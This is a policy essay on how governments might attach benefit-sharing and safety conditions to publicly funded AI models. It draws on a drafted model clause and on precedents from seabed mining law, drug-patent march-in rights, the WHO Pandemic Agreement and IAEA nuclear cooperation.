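Laws define high-risk systems in at least two ways. The EU's AI Act lists uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency patients, so the invented model would qualify. Rules for the largest models usually set thresholds by the computing power used in training. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected it to rise. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about five times that many.

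It makes more sense to apply the sharing duty to any system with enough public money in it than to limit the duty to high-risk systems, even though regulators will already have files on those. If high-risk systems are defined by compute, the limit would be perverse, because developers would have to share their most powerful models first. Defining them by a list of uses is better, but it would leave out a publicly funded tool for crop advice, which is harmless and which a recipient state might want. Drafters could instead use the high-risk label only to identify which systems need a safety check before anyone shares them.

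### What to share, with whom and when

A hospital would get limited use from a copy of the model without the documentation, the tools for adapting it, the results of clinical tests and some training for its engineers. The hospital does not need the company's methods for building the next model, and a clause requiring those would meet far more resistance.

Public and non-profit bodies in recipient states are the obvious beneficiaries. If commercial rivals could also claim the technology, developers would be subsidising their competitors, and few would sign. A ban on resale would solve most of this problem. A private clinic in a poor country may treat more patients than the state hospital, so the fund could admit such clinics case by case.

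Timing matters more for an AI model than for a mine or a medicine, because a model can be out of date within a year or two. Recipients would get an unfinished product if the developer shared the model before release, and an obsolete one if it waited three years. Sharing a year after commercial release is a reasonable compromise, provided that the developer also supplies updates.

### A model clause

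1. This clause applies when counted public support reaches $100 million, or when it reaches both $5 million and 20% of the system's development cost. Grants, state-owned compute at full cost and advance payments count. Ordinary purchases and general tax relief do not.
2. Within 12 months of commercial release, the developer shall offer the system to public and non-profit bodies in recipient states, with the documentation, adaptation tools, test results, updates and training they need to keep it in service.
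3. For a high-risk system, the safety authority shall first decide whether the developer may share it, and whether users receive the weights or hosted access.
4. Users shall pay the cost of delivery. They shall also pay, in proportion to their use, a share of the development cost that counted public support did not cover, plus a 20% return. An arbitrator shall settle disputes over price within 60 days.
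5. The developer shall obtain the right to pass on any supplier's technology that the system needs, or use something else.
6. Users shall not resell the system or pass it on.
7. Before receiving the last fifth of any grant, the developer shall deposit a working copy with an independent custodian and keep it up to date. If the developer breaks this clause and does not put matters right within 45 days of notice, the custodian shall release the copy to users, subject to paragraph 3, and the funder may reclaim the counted support with interest.
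8. These duties last five years from release and bind anyone who acquires the system.

The hypothetical medical model meets both tests in paragraph 1, with $125 million of counted support and a public share of 25%. It is high-risk, so the safety authority has to approve it.

The price then depends on the recipients' share of the model's use. Suppose public hospitals in recipient states are expected to make up 2% of that use over five years. The cost not covered by counted support is $375 million, and a 20% return brings it to $450 million, of which the hospitals' share is $9 million. If delivery and training cost another $1 million, the total is $10 million, or $200,000 a year for each of ten countries. Counting the tax relief too would lower the total by $600,000, so the differences between the table's four rows affect the trigger much more than the price.

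This formula has two weaknesses. The company recovers a little of the $25 million that taxpayers gave it in relief, and the recipients' share rises from $9 million to $45 million if they find the model so useful that they account for 10% of its use. The fund should therefore negotiate a cap on their share.

Paragraph 5 could cause the most trouble in practice. If the company trained the model on a private hospital chain's scans under a contract that forbids sharing the model, the chain can charge whatever it likes for permission once the model exists. The company has to agree sharing rights with the chain before training starts.

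The deposit in paragraph 7 is needed because repayment alone is a weak penalty. If a rival hospital group offered the company $200 million for exclusive rights in a region where the company owes the duty, the company could repay the $125 million with interest, as if it had been a public loan, and still profit. A custodian's copy removes most of the advantage of breaking the agreement, though hospitals would still struggle to use it without the company's engineers.

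### The seabed miners' duty

The most detailed precedent is a licence duty that nobody ever had to carry out. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two operations. The Authority would reserve half for developing states or its own mining company, the Enterprise.

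Neither would have had the technology to mine it. Annex III, Article 5 of the convention therefore required every miner to promise in its contract to license its technology to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not find equally good technology on such terms on the open market. "Technology" included equipment, manuals, designs, training and advice, and the legal right to use them.

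The drafters anticipated most of the ways a company might avoid the duty. A miner could use another firm's technology that was not generally for sale only if the owner promised in writing to license it to the Enterprise too. Either side could take a price dispute to binding arbitration, and a miner whose offer was too high had 45 days to lower it. A miner that broke its promises could face fines or lose its contract. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A developing state mining a reserved area could also invoke it, but only if the Enterprise had not already done so with that miner. Article 302 allowed states to withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

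In January 1982, before the convention's text was final, President Ronald Reagan said that it should not require the transfer of private technology (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. His statement, also in the Reagan Library, lists forced transfer among several objections, including too little American influence over decisions and amendments that could bind the country without its consent. He added that the states that voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output.

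Stoll (1995), in *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement*, attributes the convention's ten-year delay in entering into force mainly to industrialised countries' resistance to the mining rules. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement under which Article 5 no longer applied. Instead, the Enterprise and developing states would seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures (text at the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library). If they could not obtain it, the Authority could ask miners and their governments to help. The Enterprise would begin mining through joint ventures, and states no longer had to finance its first mine (United Nations text of the 1994 agreement).

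Stoll gives several reasons for the change. The industrialised countries would not accept the convention without it. The wider campaign for a "New International Economic Order", in which developing countries sought easier access to technology, had failed, and trade negotiators had just strengthened intellectual-property rights instead. Mining looked less profitable, and mining technology had become easier to buy, which largely ended the shortage that the duty was meant to protect recipients against.

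Article 5 was never tested, because no one had mined the deep seabed commercially. The episode does show that careful drafting cannot preserve a duty that the states with the technology reject. Even with the duty dropped, the United States has still not joined the convention.

The 45-day period for correcting an offer and the market test are both worth copying. The correction period imposes little burden and avoids needless lawsuits, and the market test prevents arguments about technology that recipients can already get. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the problems with benefit sharing. The best open models are now so close to the closed ones that a general-purpose chatbot might well fail the market test, though a medical model trained on rare clinical data probably would not. A formula is better than the phrase "fair and reasonable", because Stoll found it unclear whether the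 phrase meant an ordinary market price or preferential treatment for developing countries.

### Conditions on public money for medicine

Health agencies have more experience with conditions on public research, and the results are mixed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, now requires companies that license inventions made in its own laboratories to submit an access plan explaining how they will help patients get the product, both in the United States and in poorer countries. A company could license another manufacturer or charge less in some markets.

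The plan leaves the choice of method to the company and sets no price. The policy dates from 2025, and drugs take years to reach patients, so it has no results yet. It also covers only a small part of what NIH funds, because about a tenth of the NIH budget goes to its own laboratories and the policy excludes inventions that universities make with NIH grants.

Those inventions come under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal money. In return, the funding agency can "march in" and make the owner license the invention to someone else if, for instance, the owner is not taking steps to bring it into use or is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.

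In more than 45 years, no agency is known to have completed a march-in. NIH have refused every petition they have decided, including several about drug prices. In 2004 campaigners asked them to act after Abbott raised the American price of its HIV drug Norvir roughly fivefold. NIH replied that drug prices were a matter for Congress. They rejected a similar request over the cancer drug Xtandi in 2023. Later that year the Biden administration published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price, but never finalised it.

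The existence of the power may still lead owners to behave better, but that effect is hard to measure. Its weakness is that an official has to decide to use it, on vague grounds and against a company with good lawyers. For some of the grounds, the agency also has to wait until the owner has exhausted its appeals. A duty that starts automatically on a fixed date, as in the model clause, does not depend on an official's willingness to act.

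Governments can also abuse this discretion. In August 2025, during a political dispute between Harvard and the Trump administration, the Commerce Department told Harvard it was starting march-in proceedings over the university's patents. No compulsory licence is known to have followed. Governments could use an international version of this power in the same way, against a developer whose home government was in a dispute with them.

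The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, comes closest to an international rule on publicly funded technology. Each party has to develop policies for putting access terms into public research grants and contracts for pandemic products. The terms may include non-exclusive licences, affordable prices, publication of research results and technology transfer, but a government can comply without requiring any one of them. The agreement also describes technology transfer as something companies do willingly and on mutually agreed terms.

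Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogens and benefit sharing. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that. Governments were still negotiating the annex in early 2026, with a deadline that May. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States has left WHO and took no part in the final talks.

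AI negotiators could reasonably copy the duty to adopt a policy, because it lets each government fit the clause into its own contract law. But if they also copied the optional terms, the 30 resulting policies would probably lead to very little sharing.

### Whether developers would take the money

There is some evidence that companies turn down public money that comes with conditions. In 1989 NIH began requiring companies that worked with its scientists to charge reasonable prices for the resulting products. Companies complained that nobody could say what was reasonable, and some stayed away. NIH dropped the rule in 1995, and the number of joint research agreements rose sharply. Part of the rise came from a new, simpler type of agreement for sharing materials, so the total increase overstates the rule's effect.

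That rule threatened prices in the United States, where drug companies make much of their profit, whereas the AI clause concerns public bodies in countries where the developer may sell very little. In the example, suppose the company would lose $20 million in sales by sharing the model and thinks a leak of the weights would cost it $400 million. The support is worth $125 million to the company, which leaves a gain of $105 million after the lost sales. It would therefore refuse only if it put the chance of a leak above about 26% ($105 million divided by $400 million). A company that takes leaks seriously might put the chance that high if hundreds of hospitals held copies, and it would then accept the clause only if it allowed hosted access instead.

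A developer could also move to a country that offers funding without conditions. Seabed miners had no other source for a permit that most of the world would recognise, but dozens of governments want to attract AI companies. If only France adopted the clause, a French company might well build its next model elsewhere. The main funding countries would have to adopt similar terms at about the same time, as they would with a minimum tax. Until then, the clause is safest in programmes whose support is hard to replace, such as large allocations on public supercomputers.

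### Secrets that a contract cannot transfer

A court can more easily order a company to hand over files than make its engineers explain what they know. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, AstraZeneca willingly helped the Serum Institute of India to make its vaccine, and within a year the institute was producing tens of millions of doses a month. Moderna declined to help a WHO-backed centre in South Africa. Afrigen, which ran the centre's laboratory, used published information to make a small batch of a similar vaccine by early 2022, but had no approved product before demand collapsed.

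Model weights are easier to pass on than a vaccine manufacturing process. An engineer who has never met the developers can download an open model and have it running the same day. The secrets that are hard to transfer are about how to train the next model, which the clause does not require companies to share. A company must still teach the local team to adapt and maintain the system, and a resentful one could do this badly. The fund could hold back part of the delivery fee until the local team has restarted and retrained the system without help.

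A recipient can also leak a secret by accident. Confidentiality terms help, but a company in California would be very unlikely to collect $400 million in damages from a provincial hospital. Funders could share the risk through insurance, and the premium would reflect how dangerous insurers thought sharing was.

### Whether trade law forbids it

World Trade Organization rules are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. Article 1 of the organisation's agreement on investment measures, in the text published by the West African bloc ECOWAS, limits the agreement to measures related to trade in goods. Within that limit, it can cover conditions a company must meet to obtain an advantage, such as buying local products, according to AALCO, a legal advisory body for Asian and African governments. A clause requiring the developer to run its shared model on servers built in the recipient state could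 therefore break the rules, but a duty to share weights, documents and training probably would not.

Some regional agreements go further. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, forbids members from requiring investors to transfer technology to someone in their territory as a condition of doing business there. It also lists conditions that members may not attach to subsidies and other advantages, but technology transfer is not on that list. A technology-transfer condition is therefore safer in a funding contract than in an operating licence. The pact also restricts demands for source code as a condition of selling software, but it allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts. Whether model weights count as source code is an open question.

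Technology-sharing conditions may be harder to defend politically than legally. The United States began imposing large tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, partly because it accused China of forcing American companies to hand over technology. Critics would cite that accusation against any American official who now defended mandatory sharing, even in return for public money. The best reply is that companies can avoid the condition by declining the grant.

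### When hardly any of the money is public

The most serious objection is that the clause would not bind the companies that matter most. A $100 million grant, enough to trigger the model clause on its own, is about 0.015% of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are likely to spend on compute clusters in 2026. No leading developer needs such a grant, and any that disliked the condition would decline it.

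Governments pay these companies mostly as customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts could trigger the clause if ordinary purchases counted, but defence ministries are among the buyers least likely to insist that a supplier share its technology with foreign governments. Tax breaks are larger. Virginia gave up $928 million in one year through its sales-tax exemption for data centres, according to the state legislature's auditors. But a data centre may train or run hundreds of models for many customers, so nobody could sensibly assign the relief to any one model.

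The developers that would meet the threshold are mostly smaller. If India paid the full 40% of the cost of Sarvam AI's 18 million subsidised chip-hours, for example, the subsidy came to roughly $8 million. The duty to share would then apply to Sarvam if computing made up at least half of its costs. In that case, a clause meant to help countries catch up would apply to a start-up in Bengaluru but not to OpenAI. Other publicly funded developers already share their technology. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in 2025 with open weights and an account of its training data.

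Raising the minimum from $5 million to $50 million would exempt most start-ups, but the clause would then cover very few systems. That may be acceptable for now. Europe's planned gigafactories will put public money into much larger computing centres, and a condition is far easier to include in the first contracts than to add after companies have built businesses around those contracts.

An operating licence would cover the privately funded leaders, but a technology-sharing duty in it would be harder to justify than the one on seabed miners. The deep seabed belonged to no single state, so the other states could plausibly set terms for access to it. A company that trains a model with its own chips and money has a stronger claim to keep the result, whatever it owes to the people whose writing it used. The United States, where most of these companies are based, would be as unlikely to accept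 the duty now as it was in 1982.

Recipient states might do better by attaching conditions to something private developers need from them. The Law of the Sea Convention also lets coastal states require foreign fishing fleets to transfer fishing technology in return for access to their waters. Stoll treats this as a legitimate exchange, and it provoked far less argument than the mining rule. Since 2011, companies that receive flu viruses through WHO's network have had to sign contracts promising benefits in return. Their options include setting aside vaccine doses and licensing their technology, and vaccine makers have mostly chosen doses.

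A health ministry with 20 million patient records, or a group of countries with hundreds of hours of speech in languages that no company has recorded, could offer a similar bargain, even to a developer that had taken no public money. Either could license its data on condition that public hospitals and schools at home may use the resulting model at cost. The contract would need patients' and speakers' consent and strict limits on what the developer may do with the data. It would work only where the data are scarce, and a small country negotiating alone would probably get poor terms.

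## Setting safety conditions on what is shared

A model that helps a public laboratory identify a new virus might also help someone create one. The systems that would help recipient states most may therefore be the most dangerous to share. Much of what a technology fund would buy, such as speech recordings in Luganda or a tool for spotting maize disease, cannot cause a catastrophe. But the more capable a shared model is, the more control its owner will want to keep, and the less it will belong to the recipient in practice.

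### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the recipient gains | What the giver can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Finished results, such as flood forecasts or translated textbooks | Nearly all misuse, because the giver runs the model and chooses the questions |
| Hosted access | Answers to its own questions, and sometimes a version adapted to its needs | Requests that the provider's filters catch, and all further use once the provider closes the account |
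| Weights held by a licensed local operator | A service that survives a broken foreign connection, with data that stays at home | Open misuse, through inspection and loss of the licence, but not every secret copy |
| Full weights | A model to run, change and pass on indefinitely | Hardly anything, apart from the sale of more chips and newer versions |
| Training know-how | The ability to build the next model | Nothing that the recipient has already learned |

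The risk rises from the top row to the bottom only if the model stays the same. A full copy of a small translation model is much less dangerous than hosted access to a leading general-purpose model, and know-how is of limited use to a country with few chips. A safety authority should therefore assess what the model can do before choosing a row.

It is hard to judge whether a model is safe to share. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that testing for dangerous abilities is still an immature science and that rewording a test can change the result a good deal. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. An authority that relies on these tests will sometimes hold back a harmless model, and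 it will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

Hosted access is safer for the provider but can be riskier for the recipient. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The outages spread through banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A health ministry that relied on a model hosted in one of those data centres would have lost access to it.

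### Belfield's two options

Belfield considers this choice for a project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Under the first option, people in all participating countries would use the models through a central programming interface. The weights would stay in one well-guarded place, which would make theft and misuse less likely.

Under the second option, the project would send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. These operators could adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it within the country, and their users would get faster answers. Someone would have to monitor the operators to make sure they did not copy the model or give it dangerous abilities through further training.

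Belfield compares the second option to a plant that produces low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs, and ships it to the stations under international inspection. The comparison helps explain the need for monitoring but understates the risk of theft. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, which makes the theft harder to detect than a theft of uranium.

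The risk of losing the weights also grows with the number of operators. Suppose each operator has a 2% chance a year, an invented figure, of losing them to a thief or through an employee's carelessness, and that these risks are independent. Over five years, the chance of at least one loss is about 10% with one operator (1 − 0.98⁵) and 64% with ten (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Using two regional operators instead of ten would reduce it to about 18%.

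Even 2% may be optimistic. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND. That level is roughly what is needed to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A ministry with 25 AI specialists is unlikely to do better than the companies did then.

Both options are for participating allies. In a footnote, Belfield leaves access for the Global South to further research and observes that many international agreements look more like deals than acts of fairness. A global fund could combine the two options by arranging hosted access to a strong model and giving each country the full weights of a weaker one as a backup. If the connection failed or the donor withdrew access, the nurses could still use the weaker model.

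### What open models have changed

As Mozilla's comparison showed, the best open models are now nearly as good as the closed ones. China releases several of its leading models with open weights, and Stauffacher points out that any country can use and adapt them, whichever bloc it belongs to. If a fund attached strict conditions to a model no better than these, recipients would download an open one instead, and the conditions would not make anyone safer.

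A treaty also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose some of the strictest controls in any draft agreement, but accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They would instead limit how much further training anyone could give those models.

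Conditions on sharing a model are effective only when it is clearly better than the open models. The authority could check this with the market test from the seabed convention. When a model is not clearly better, donors' influence comes from the chips, computing time, updates and technical support they provide. That influence may be shrinking too, because more capable models now run on small devices, outside the large data centres that most proposals aim to supervise.

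If an open model turns out to be dangerous, no clause in a grant agreement will help. The fund would do more good by paying for defences, such as disease surveillance or secure hospital software. But developers may stop publishing their best weights, or governments may forbid it. The gap between open and closed models would then widen, and the fund's conditions would matter more.

### What recipients might have to accept

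A donor could require a country to pass safety laws before sharing anything with it. A country that trains no large models would waste scarce officials on a full licensing system. Its laws would only need to make one body responsible for the shared system and require that body to report serious incidents. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional safety institutes to serve countries without their own testers, and a fund could reasonably pay for these.

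The compute pool could screen its users. One proposal in the same review would require cloud companies to check who a customer is and what the computing is for, much as banks check their clients, and to report customers who match a government's description of high risk. As with merit reviews, the pool should check small requests lightly and question large ones more closely. It should also give reasons when it refuses a request, because screening can easily shut out people who only share a name or nationality with someone on a list.

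A recipient's promise to use the technology only for peaceful purposes is weak protection on its own. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". "Peaceful" is even vaguer for AI, since the same model can translate a school textbook and an intercepted message, so a useful pledge would list the forbidden uses.

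Inspectors can check whether a recipient keeps its commitments. Belfield proposes that they visit only the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering, so they wouldn't need to see what the chips are computing. Even these limited inspections could take years to negotiate. Governments settled the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model inspection agreement about thirteen years after the agency was founded.

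A recipient that breaks the rules could lose access. An abrupt cut-off would punish patients and farmers for what their government did, so it is better to stop new chips and large computing jobs first and leave basic services running. The UN Security Council set a precedent in 2006, when it restricted the IAEA's technical help to Iran but exempted food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The agency then halted or limited 22 projects and let others continue.

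### The bargain in "Chips for Peace"

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the best-known plan for exchanging AI benefits for safety, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep advanced chips and high-risk models from non-member states. Sharing would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

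O'Keefe's plan would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute to programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. Recipients would take the lead in choosing the support, which might be cheap access to leading models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. The plan sets no amount or formula for contributions, and O'Keefe admits that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

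The hardest requirement is that sharing must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a state should not be able to collect weights and chips, leave the group and keep them. But a recipient that wants independence needs assets that nobody can take back. Those assets protect it if a donor changes its mind, and they also make it a risk to everyone else. Careful drafting cannot remove this conflict, so a fund can only decide which models are harmless enough for the recipient's interest to come first.

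Under Belfield's version, a "Secure Chips Agreement", the few allied countries that make nearly all the most advanced AI chips would export large quantities only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Countries that failed to comply could apply again later. Belfield expects the threat of being refused chips to work because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so stockpiling is little help.

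The agreement offers permission to buy chips, which is worth a lot to Saudi Arabia but very little to Malawi. The new agency would also promote skills and computing infrastructure, but others would have to pay for most of this. Belfield concedes that the agreement might seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. He replies that American export controls already divide the world, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in.

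### What the draft treaties bind states to do

The article on sharing benefits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one sentence, in which states promise to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" that would distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It specifies no sum, deadline or responsible body. The draft treaty's ban on powerful systems, by contrast, includes a numerical limit, annual reviews and plans for an enforcement agency.

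The phrasing is close to the promise states made in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, countries without nuclear weapons still complain that it has produced little.

In their preamble, Scher and colleagues speak of "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding the dangers. Preambles seldom create duties, but the operative rules are much firmer. Only members could own AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. The two small servers in the $21 million country budget would be exactly at the limit if they held H100s and over it if they held newer chips.

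*Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a closely related draft, would fund control and assistance separately. All members would pay for the regular budget on a scale based on the UN's, while capacity-building, including "beneficial uses of safe AI", would depend on voluntary contributions.

Stauffacher argues that a binding agreement on extreme risks will attract few countries unless it includes access that is "real, funded, and early", but does not draft an article. The binding rules would cover only systems above a very high threshold and would apply equally to American, Chinese and open models.

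The threshold determines how much these agreements would interfere with a fund's work. The table converts the limits into chip-hours at the compute pool's rate of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour.

| Limit | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: training needs approval | 10²² | 7,100 | $21,000 |
| Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 71,000 | $214,000 |
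| Scher and colleagues: ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 710,000 | $2.1m |
| Stauffacher: binding rules begin, low estimate | 10²⁶ | 71 million | $214m |

Adapting a model to one language takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, well below all four limits. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the pool could still support thousands of such projects, but it could not train a new model like DeepSeek V3. Stauffacher's rules would apply only if the pool used most of a year's computing on a single model.

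Miotti's cap of 10²⁴ is much harsher because it covers possessing and using models as well as training them. Most recent models with 70 billion weights took more computing than that to train, so a ministry could not legally run them. In 2023 the cap would have affected only a few of the largest systems, but today it would rule out much of what a fund would want to share.

### The nuclear bargain

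All these plans borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help would pay particular attention to the needs of developing areas. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the treaty, so these governments found the bargain acceptable, though many also wanted to stop their neighbours from building a bomb.

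The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. Its technical cooperation programme sends equipment and experts and trains local staff, mostly for medicine, farming and water management. In the 1990s, for example, it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing sterilised males.

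The programme aims to raise a little over €90 million a year in voluntary contributions and helps roughly 150 countries and territories. That is about €600,000 each, or around an eighth of what the imaginary country with the $21 million grant would receive in a year. The IAEA's inspections cost more than €150 million a year, and members must pay for them through its regular budget.

Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades. They want funding for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable". Many IAEA resolutions include that phrase, but the payments are still not compulsory. Developing countries also object that the main suppliers formed a group to restrict exports of sensitive technology, including equipment for enriching uranium. In 2008 that group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty, so members that had given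 up nuclear weapons could fairly question what they had gained by doing so.

Donors have also had complaints. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the programme had given more than $55 million over about a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A 2014 study by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for that help, so the study does not prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes. The finding is still a good reason to treat help with the most sensitive steps in the fuel cycle differently from help with cancer treatment.

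### The fuel bank and a possible AI version

The IAEA's fuel bank addresses a narrower problem. A country that buys reactor fuel abroad may fear that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons, and so decide to enrich its own uranium, which would also bring it closer to a bomb. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel reserve if governments added $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so.

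Since 2019 the IAEA's fuel bank has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large reactor for roughly three years. A country can buy from it at market price if its normal supply has failed, it cannot get fuel elsewhere and its inspection record is in order. Some developing countries suspected that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology, so the IAEA's board made clear that countries could use it without giving up any rights. No country is known to have drawn on it. It can still be worth having as insurance, but it is impossible to tell whether it has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium.

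An AI fund could keep a similar reserve of computing time for countries that follow the rules but still lose their supplier. The national health chatbot in the compute budget needs about 500,000 chip-hours a year. Running one in each of 20 countries for a year would take 10 million chip-hours, or $30 million at $3 per chip-hour. Chips don't keep for decades as uranium does, so the fund should buy options on computing time from companies in at least two countries rather than stockpile chips. It would also need the weights of a suitable model, in case the supplier withdrew those too.

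Such a reserve would make conditions easier to accept, because a government is more likely to agree to inspections if a donor cannot shut down its clinics over an unrelated dispute.

### Whether conditions buy safety or control

The case for conditions is strongest where one country's mistake can hurt people elsewhere. A stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens every country, and poor countries with weak health systems might suffer most. Conditions can also make sharing possible. A legislature that would never release a powerful model without supervision might agree to monitored access, and recipients would be better off with monitored access than with none.

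But the states that write the conditions have interests besides safety. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advises Washington to help other countries obtain useful AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". It supports data centres in the Gulf with safeguards to ensure that the host countries "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A rule meant to preserve that lead may be sensible American policy, but it is not a safety rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also recommends that the United States use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states".

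The purpose of the controls can also change. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A country that had accepted inspections to buy chips might wonder why China could pay instead.

O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, and that offer will be more attractive if Western terms are strict. Heavy conditions on ordinary tools could therefore push countries towards suppliers that impose none, and donors would lose any influence they had over the dangerous tools.

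On balance, safety conditions are justified for models and amounts of computing that could contribute to mass harm, and hard to justify for anything else. Each condition should name the danger it is meant to prevent. A board that gives recipients half the votes should decide whether a country has broken a condition, rather than a single donor. A condition should lapse if the recipient could get the same model freely elsewhere.

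It also matters whether donors accept the rules themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only voluntarily, and other countries have resented this from the start. Scher and colleagues do better here, because their treaty would open American and Chinese data centres to inspection along with everyone else's. But it would also give the United States and China each a veto over the main decisions. A regional centre in Nairobi that wanted to train a medium-sized Swahili model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.
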